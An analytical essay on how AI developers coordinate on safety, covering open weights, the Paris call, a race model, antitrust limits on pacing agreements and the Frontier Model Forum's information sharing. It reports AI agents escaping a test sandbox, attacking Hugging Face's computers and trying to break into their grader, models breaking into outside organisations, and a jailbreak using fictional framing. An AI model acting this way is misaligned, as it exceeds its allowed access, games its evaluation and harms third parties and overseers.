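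Developers' interests also differ according to whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, fix weaknesses quickly or switch the model off. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can't recall those copies, and users can often remove their safeguards with a little further training. A joint rule that every developer must be able to shut down its models would therefore be fairly easy for Anthropic to follow, but incompatible with publishing weights if it covered downloaded copies. Developers of open models also gain less from shared warnings about jailbreaks, because determined users don't need a jailbreak to get past the safeguards.

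Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that build large models. Its sales depend on how much computing they do in total, so a rule that slows training reduces those sales whichever developer obeys it. But Nvidia has more at stake than the firm with only 10 to lose, because a disaster that made governments or customers turn away from AI would hurt it badly. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that predictions that AI could destroy humanity weren't "grounded on science" and that making them was irresponsible. If he believes that, he expects safety work of this kind to prevent very little, and no realistic penalty would look worthwhile to him. His view also suits Nvidia's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from that interest.

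Developers also differ in how much a safety scandal would hurt them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta could survive on their other businesses. King and Lenox's results suggest that specialists should be keener on joint programmes, because damage to the industry's reputation hurts everything they sell. Trout describes a pressure in the other direction. Many AI companies are start-ups that lose money and need fast growth to keep their investors, so their most obvious threat is falling behind rather than a rare disaster. The same specialist may therefore want industry-wide rules but still cut corners while there are none.

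李 writes that the White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and had drafted an executive order, but that the plan stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly opposed it. The administration then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the companies that wanted joint rules lost the outside enforcement that could have bound the others. That left a group of three, about the size at which voluntary effort can just be sustained in the example. The real companies' costs and losses are unknown, so the match may be a coincidence.

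### The Paris call

The companies had another chance to declare themselves on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads together, partly by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the signatories:

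- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign, as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, points out. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI aren't on the list of companies either. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the German agency report *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* doesn't name Britain, Japan or the United States among the signatories. The call remains open, so any of them may still join.

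The developers who signed promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts test the models, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal supervision. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will also develop a common framework for evaluations, publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and improve how they warn one another about serious incidents.

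Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contains no timetable and no sanctions. The call resembles early Responsible Care in that respect, and a company can sign it, get good publicity and change very little.

Three members of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the text, while the other three, Amazon, Google and Meta, did not, even though it carried no penalties. The Forum has one declared goal, but its members evidently can still disagree about matters within its mandate.

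The split may reflect companies' exposure or their location. Nine of the ten companies that signed sell little besides AI, and the exception, Microsoft, has large businesses elsewhere. This is close to the pattern that King and Lenox found in chemicals. Six of the ten also have their headquarters outside the United States, and a French president's invitation may appeal more to them. Openness explains less than one might expect, since the signatories include Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both publish the weights of some of their models, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. These three may have read the promise about interrupting models as covering only the copies they run themselves.

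Cohere's decision to sign in Paris is quite consistent with its earlier complaint. Gomez had objected to the American leaders writing the rules, and there his company signed alongside them on equal terms.

Google's absence is harder to interpret, because Google belongs to the Forum, its AI chief has proposed outside tests, and it is helping to plan the standards authority. Lenox distinguishes free riders, which stay out of a programme and make no effort, from "loners", which stay out but do the work anyway. He also describes "laggards", which join and do nothing. Somebody has to check what each company does to tell loners from free riders, or laggards from companies that mean what they signed, because a list of signatures shows only who joined.

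### Which joint tasks need a penalty

The six-firm example gives a rough way to sort joint tasks. If a precaution prevents the same harm as before and costs a firm less than 3 a year, the firm gains by taking it even if no other firm does. If it costs between 3 and 18, every firm gains when all take it, but each is tempted to skip it. Above 18, the firms lose even when all take it, and only preventing harm to the public could justify it. For a firm with a tenth as much to lose, the limits are 0.3 and 1.8, so it would expect to lose from many tasks that its rivals would happily agree on.

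Nobody can put real numbers on AI safety work, but the order of the tasks seems fairly clear:

| Joint task | Cost to the company that does it | Who gains | Does it need a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods and definitions | Staff time | Every company that uses them | No |
| Warnings about new attacks on models | Small, unless the warning reveals a weakness | The companies that receive them | Only exclusion of those that never contribute |
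| Research on rare catastrophes | Large, and due long before any benefit | Everybody, once published | Compulsory fees, or public money |
| Reports of a company's own accidents | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Mostly rivals and the public | Yes, for concealment |
| Expensive safeguards, delayed releases, shutdowns | Lost sales | Rivals and the public | Yes |

Developers should be able to work together on common test methods even when their interests differ on almost everything else, including regulation. A developer saves money by using a good test that others helped design, and it keeps that saving even if a rival refuses to use the test. The danger is that developers will agree on tests that all of them can pass.

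Developers that share warnings about new attacks can stop sending them to a company that never sends any itself. Even without inspections or fines, the threat of losing access gives companies a reason to contribute. The threat is weaker against a developer of open models, to whom the warnings are less useful, and it fails if a company can pretend that it had nothing to report.

Published research can't be withheld from those who didn't pay for it. Trout argues that this is especially a problem for safety research, because its costs come early and its results are ideas that spread easily. An industry body can partly solve this by charging members a fixed fee, as the Forum does, but a company that sees too little benefit can leave and still read the research. Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that they would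 jointly own and all have to join. Their premiums could pay for research on preventing the losses. He concedes that such an insurer wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' current products. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says that his employer didn't fund the work.

Of the joint safety tasks, developers' reporting of their own accidents is the most likely to appear to work better than it does. Other developers can learn a great deal from an honest report, but it gives journalists, plaintiffs and rivals something to use against the company that wrote it. Confidentiality reduces that risk, but only a penalty for concealment removes the temptation to keep quiet about an accident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

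A delayed release is even more costly, because the company loses sales to the rivals that benefit from its caution. The weakness of private associations matters most here. A company can escape an association's penalties by resigning, and competition law limits what the remaining members may do to it. INPO's members can't resign so easily, because they would lose their coverage from the industry's mutual insurer and attract the attention of a regulator that can close their plants. To have a similar hold on its members, an AI association would need to control something they would find equally hard to do without. A government could provide this by buying only from members in good standing, an option that Lenox lists for self-regulation in general. That would matter to a developer that sells to government departments, but hardly at all to one that gives its models away or earns its money from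 advertising. Only a law that also applies to non-members would bind such a company.

Governments can also make it easier for outsiders to tell companies apart. Lenox points to the Toxic Release Inventory, which allows the public to blame a particular factory instead of the whole chemical industry. The repository that the Paris signatories promised could do some of this for AI if it names companies and reports comparable results. But the inventory records how many pounds of chemicals were actually released, and no existing test can measure how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe.

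## Commercial pressure, agreements to slow down and competition law

When a rival is only a few weeks behind, a developer that delays a release can lose its lead as well as some sales. A developer that expects a race therefore has good reason not to promise to stop, or to promise to stop only if others do too.

An agreement among AI developers to hold back their products would end the race, but it may be illegal, because competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements between rivals.

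### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

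μ measures how much skill matters. If it is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and if it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point (0.01 divided by μ), and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already has a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster one percentage point more likely. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.4. Every team settles there, so the chance of disaster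 is 60%, although no team wants one. With *n* teams, the formula is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so two teams with the same μ and *e* would choose complete safety.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* at 1 a lead of 0.3 buys a safety level of 0.3. For μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

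| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually increase the danger, but extra teams can reduce it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats several others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

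In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it is always safest for teams not to know how close each of them is to winning. Bodies that exist to share information can still be useful, because a developer can tell its rivals how its AI system got past a safeguard without revealing much about its progress. Sharing its training schedule would reveal much more, so the model gives a safety reason, in addition to the legal ones, for keeping schedules out of safety meetings. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and they acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

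A developer that believes its rivals are reckless, or that an authoritarian state might win, has high enmity (*e*) for what it considers ethical reasons. In the model, it will cut its precautions just as a company that hates losing money would.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, teams run one race for one prize, and a disaster can happen only at the end. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can learn from small accidents. Customers, courts and regulators can also punish a careless developer. The teams in the model have no way to make promises or check whether they are kept.

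Promises are the subject of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who wrote it at OpenAI. They treat the race as a collective action problem that companies may be able to solve. A company is more likely to cooperate, they argue, under five conditions:

- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
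- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by cheating on those who do.
- It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the six-firm example, a penalty changes the fourth condition by making it less profitable to skip the effort. Askell and her co-authors also suggest ways to change the other conditions. Companies can do safety research together, let outsiders inspect parts of their work, and correct exaggerated beliefs about how fierce the race is. Correcting those beliefs matters because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are neglecting safety may start to neglect it too. Their advice seems sound, but they wrote before chatbots became a large business, when a company had much less to lose by waiting.

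Competition might also reward safety directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals then copy the speed as well as the good practices, which isn't worth it if the best practices are still inadequate. The effect also depends on what recruits can see, and they can't judge the risk of a catastrophe any better than customers can.

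### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, originally committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

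The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This argument is reasonable, and it is very close to what the model predicts when all developers know each other's capabilities. In that case the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a pledge that lapses when the lead is small gives the least protection when the race is closest.

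Critics worried about losing a fixed limit. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, warned in the same article that danger could now build up slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Under the old pledge, Anthropic itself would have judged whether its safeguards were adequate, but outsiders could at least have accused it of breaking a promise.

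Anthropic didn't entirely give up the idea of pausing. In June it raised the possibility of a pause that several developers would coordinate and verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then act on it.

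### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, two developers stopped some of their work. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computers, and they tried to break into the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

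OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its *Path to Astra* adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said, according to the Associated Press, that it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October.

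These pauses count against the simplest reading of the model, in which a developer in a close race never slows down alone. They also show the value of small accidents, which the model leaves out. But most of them can still fit the model, because a company that discovers it has been taking more risk than it intended has a reason to return to the level it chose, even if it is as competitive as before. The summer pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work. The shelved release is stronger evidence against the model, because OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. A long pause not prompted by an accident would be stronger still, but neither company has tried one.

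### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which was speeding up progress, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day.

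Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
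3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step makes the second more credible, since a developer is unlikely to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are too. In Askell et al.'s terms, it builds trust and limits how much a company loses if a rival cheats. The first step has already proved harder to carry out than to announce. According to thezvi, developers have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees, partly to protect the developers' intellectual property.

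Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports.

### What American competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

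Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, are illegal "per se", meaning that the court doesn't consider their motive or effect. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

Most other agreements come under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. If necessary, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

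Safety has a limited place in this balance. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by telling the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable, which only Congress could decide. AI developers could defend a joint test by saying that it helps customers compare models, but defending a joint delay by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be much the same argument as the engineers made.

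Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A developer can pause alone without violating it, and two developers can both pause if each decides independently. But if their chief executives discussed pausing first, a court may well infer an agreement.

### Sharing findings, agreeing on tests and agreeing to wait

Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies were unlikely to get into legal trouble for exchanging technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this covered information such as the signatures of known threats and ways to defend against them, but not prices, customers, output or strategic plans. Warnings about jailbreaks or escaped agents are much the same kind of information, as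 long as they don't reveal what a company will release and when.

Agreeing on tests is somewhat riskier. A common test makes products easier to compare, but companies can also design it to keep a rival out. In the 1980s American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role in setting standards didn't protect the steel companies from liability. Developers of closed models could do something similar by agreeing on a test that no downloadable model could pass. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether a competitor's model clears it. The risk is lower if outsiders help write the test and each developer decides for itself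 what to do with the result.

An agreement to delay products is by far the riskiest of the three. Holland & Knight warn that plaintiffs can describe it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A court might treat it as illegal per se or, because its safety purpose makes it unusual, examine it under the rule of reason. Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to overcome the precedent in the engineers' case.

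An agreement to slow down can look like a cartel because it saves the developers money. Suppose each leading developer spends $3 billion on a new model every six months, mainly because its rivals do. If they all agree to wait nine months instead, each spends $4 billion a year rather than $6 billion, and none falls behind the others. Each saves $2 billion a year whether or not it uses the extra time for safety. A genuine safety agreement would therefore need terms that a cartel wouldn't want, such as outside evaluators who check how the developers use the time, and an end to the delay once a model passes its tests.

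### Partial protection for research ventures and standards bodies

Congress has given some joint work limited protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to judge covered activities under the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time also faces only single damages, instead of triple, if it loses an antitrust suit.

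Joint research on how to test a model could plausibly qualify for the law's protection. A joint slowdown is a poor fit for it, because the law generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. Holland & Knight therefore describe the law's protection for pacing agreements as only partial.

A standards body with a narrow goal can qualify for the protection, but its procedures must be open and balance the interests involved, with due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A group like the Frontier Model Forum, with six members and no outsiders on its board, would struggle to meet these conditions if it wrote standards itself. Even when a body qualifies, the protection does not extend to the companies that take part in it.

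Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Such letters and other guidance describe how the agencies will use their own discretion. They can't create an exemption, and private plaintiffs or state governments can still sue. Only Congress could fully protect developers for a slowdown, so Amodei's request for the government to "issue" a waiver is ambiguous.

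It is hard to measure how much the present uncertainty deters useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation alone may discourage clearly beneficial joint testing and information-sharing. An analysis in Lawfare proposes new legal protection for safety work, perhaps modelled on the exemption that Congress created for sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and aicentral reports that they had issued no replacement by the summer of 2026. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Developers were already sharing information, which supports his argument for that kind of work.

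### The dispute of September 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said three days after Amodei's essay that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver. The two companies were mostly talking about different activities, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development. Amodei also wanted limits on speed, so his phrase "safety conversations" understated his request. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

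Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, because competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Officials from both parties therefore agreed that developers can work together on safety, but developers that want to agree on a pace of development can't take reassurance from these statements.

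Aidan Gomez, the head of the competing company Cohere, made the same charge. He accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel", though his blog post used milder wording, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he considers the risks real but wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

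Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere and a slowdown isn't meant to protect Anthropic's position, it could still do so.

The best reply to this charge is that pacing would bind only the leaders. A post on X, archived by The Code and apparently written by Amodei, says that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. The post also points out that the safety laws Anthropic supported exempt smaller developers. It would be unusual for a cartel to let its challengers catch up. But the race model suggests that as the followers close the gap, the safety level the leader would choose if the agreement ended falls. Followers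 that reached the frontier would also have to join the agreement, on terms that others had written.

The courts may consider the matter before Congress does. On 18 September, a group of AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but allege an unlawful agreement to slow it down, citing Amodei's essay and the other executives' public support for it. They will presumably need more evidence, because publicly agreeing with an essay is not by itself a contract to follow it. Still, the case shows why a favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't settle a developer's worries, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

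The department has been more open than the FTC. In April its acting antitrust chief said he was willing to consider "creative solutions", though not at the expense of stopping unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In the week after Amodei's essay, his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on cyberattacks to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In December the department published a memo on AI, but it covered how companies should handle their own use of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

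Congress was considering a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. This was narrower than a licence to slow down. It would give firmer protection to the least risky of the three acts, without changing the protection for the most risky.

### Does a narrow safety mandate help?

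A narrow mandate helps a joint body in court mainly by keeping legally risky subjects out of its discussions. If the body deals only with safety, its members have no reason to bring sales staff or discuss prices, and its lawyers can more easily show that each exchange of information serves a legitimate purpose. A trade association that also handles marketing and exports gives its members more opportunities to collude. Mondaq similarly advises defining the collaboration narrowly, limiting sensitive exchanges and leaving each company to make its own decisions.

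But a good purpose doesn't make a harmful agreement lawful, as the engineers learned. A case against American carmakers is an even closer precedent. In the 1950s the carmakers set up a joint programme to develop equipment to reduce pollution from cars, and agreed to share their patents on it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to delay the equipment, since no company could gain an advantage by installing it first. The companies settled that year without admitting the charge. The programme's goal was as narrow as any AI safety body's, but its members could still use it to slow progress towards that goal.

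A narrow goal is an even weaker answer to the cartel charge. Gomez, Ferguson and Karpf object to who would write the rules and who would profit from them, and that objection applies to a body controlled by three leading developers, however sincerely it cares about safety. Giving real votes to trailing developers, customers and independent scientists would answer the objection better. This would broaden the body's membership without giving it a second goal, but would slow agreement.

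The cleanest way to limit the speed of development itself is for a government to do it. A developer that obeys a law makes no agreement with its rivals, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together even for laws that would hurt other companies. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed legislation to limit AI that builds its own successors. OpenAI also argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace. But legislators would depend on the leading developers for much of what they know about frontier models, so Gomez's question about who writes the rules would still apply.

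## What developers will share and what they keep secret

American competition law leaves developers fairly free to exchange safety findings, but it doesn't give them a reason to. When a developer finds a hole in its safeguards, or learns that one of its models has broken into somebody's computers, whether it tells others depends on how much the news would harm it and who would receive it.

### What each kind of information costs to reveal

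| Information | Cost to the company that reveals it | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards, such as jailbreaks | Small if rivals have the same flaw, larger if they don't | They can close the same hole |
| Threats seen in use, such as a criminal group's accounts and methods | Small, though it shows what the company monitors | They can look for the same attackers |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Modest for a released model, large for an unreleased one | Governments can prepare, and rivals learn how far ahead the company is |
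| Incidents | Embarrassment, lawsuits and attention from regulators | Victims can protect themselves, and rivals can avoid the same mistake |
| Training methods | Very large | Rivals can build better models at lower cost |
| Model weights | Largest of all | Rivals get the whole model without paying to train it |

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) separates companies' trade secrets, which are the weights, training methods, training data and chip designs, from the information that governments and the public need. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, so stealing them takes some skill. A training secret may be a single sentence that a researcher can remember and take to their next employer.

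Toner's list of what outsiders need includes test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue, the companies' reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough, and data on how much of their research AI now does. She says these overlap very little with trade secrets, so companies can't use intellectual property as a general excuse for silence.

That seems right for most of her list. The exceptions are test results for unreleased models and data on automated research, because rivals could use both to judge how close the race is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, everybody is less careful when they know this. Toner suggests choosing who receives sensitive results. A company can give them to the government, or let an auditor examine them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. That works for oversight, but not for sharing within an association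 of competitors, where every recipient is a rival.

Rival developers can most easily share information about a flaw that all their models have. Suppose a researcher at one of six companies finds that wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story gets past the safeguards of all six companies' models. If she tells the other five, they learn nothing about how her company trains its model, and her company loses no customers when they fix the flaw. Her company even benefits a little, since a scandal at any of the six would hurt the whole industry.

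Suppose she invents a training method that makes such stories fail. Sharing it would do more for safety, but it would give away expensive work and perhaps a selling point. It might also reveal how the company trains its models more generally. If the flaw exists only in her company's model, the other five have little use for the information, although customers and regulators might want it very much.

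Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text can help a tester see why a model did something. It is also very useful for training a competing model. Companies therefore usually hide the full text from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*. Outside testers may lose access to it too.

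### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum first shared information through briefings on material that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Meanwhile, the members' lawyers and technical experts worked out what else the companies could exchange. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*).

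The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards or corrupt it, for instance by planting bad examples in its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, together with information about who is behind them.
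- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

These roughly match the top three rows of the table above. Incidents have no category of their own, so a developer whose agents escaped from a test would have to share the flaw the agents used or the ability they displayed. The agreement does not cover training methods or weights.

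A member first decides whether a piece of information belongs to one of the categories and whether to share it. If it decides to share, it sends the information through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, which only the six member companies can use. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information, such as improving their safeguards, tests or threat detection, or generating training data that fixes a known safety gap.

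The limits on use make the channel more attractive to a company that worries about helping its rivals. But they are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a competitor's model has become much better at planning long tasks can't forget it when she returns to product work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update published on 16 February 2026, reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across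 member firms".

Outsiders can't verify most of this. The update doesn't report how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them, or whether each company contributed. It gives no example of a particular flaw that one company found and another fixed. Its examples of shared information are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Companies lose little by sharing most of these, as one would expect in a voluntary scheme. Telling one another about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models would be a much greater achievement, but outsiders couldn't confirm whether members were doing so.

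Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the median time to a fix and the number of members that contributed without naming any company or helping attackers much.

### Is stopping the copying of models a safety use?

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Toner's testimony two weeks later also says that AI companies share some information about distillation, citing Bloomberg. She adds, based on private conversations, that company lawyers advise limiting the exchange because of competition law.

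The companies have reason to discuss the copying of their models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Meserole told Congress that when developers openly release a copied model without the original's safeguards, malicious people of all kinds can misuse it.

The companies draw the line at whether a model's owner permits the distillation, which the safety argument doesn't explain. The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, and says that adversarial distillation often involves breaking the developer's terms of use. Toner likewise explains that the American companies found a breach of their terms because the Chinese developers were training models that would compete with theirs. A rival that copied a model would still be breaking the rules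 even if it added excellent safeguards.

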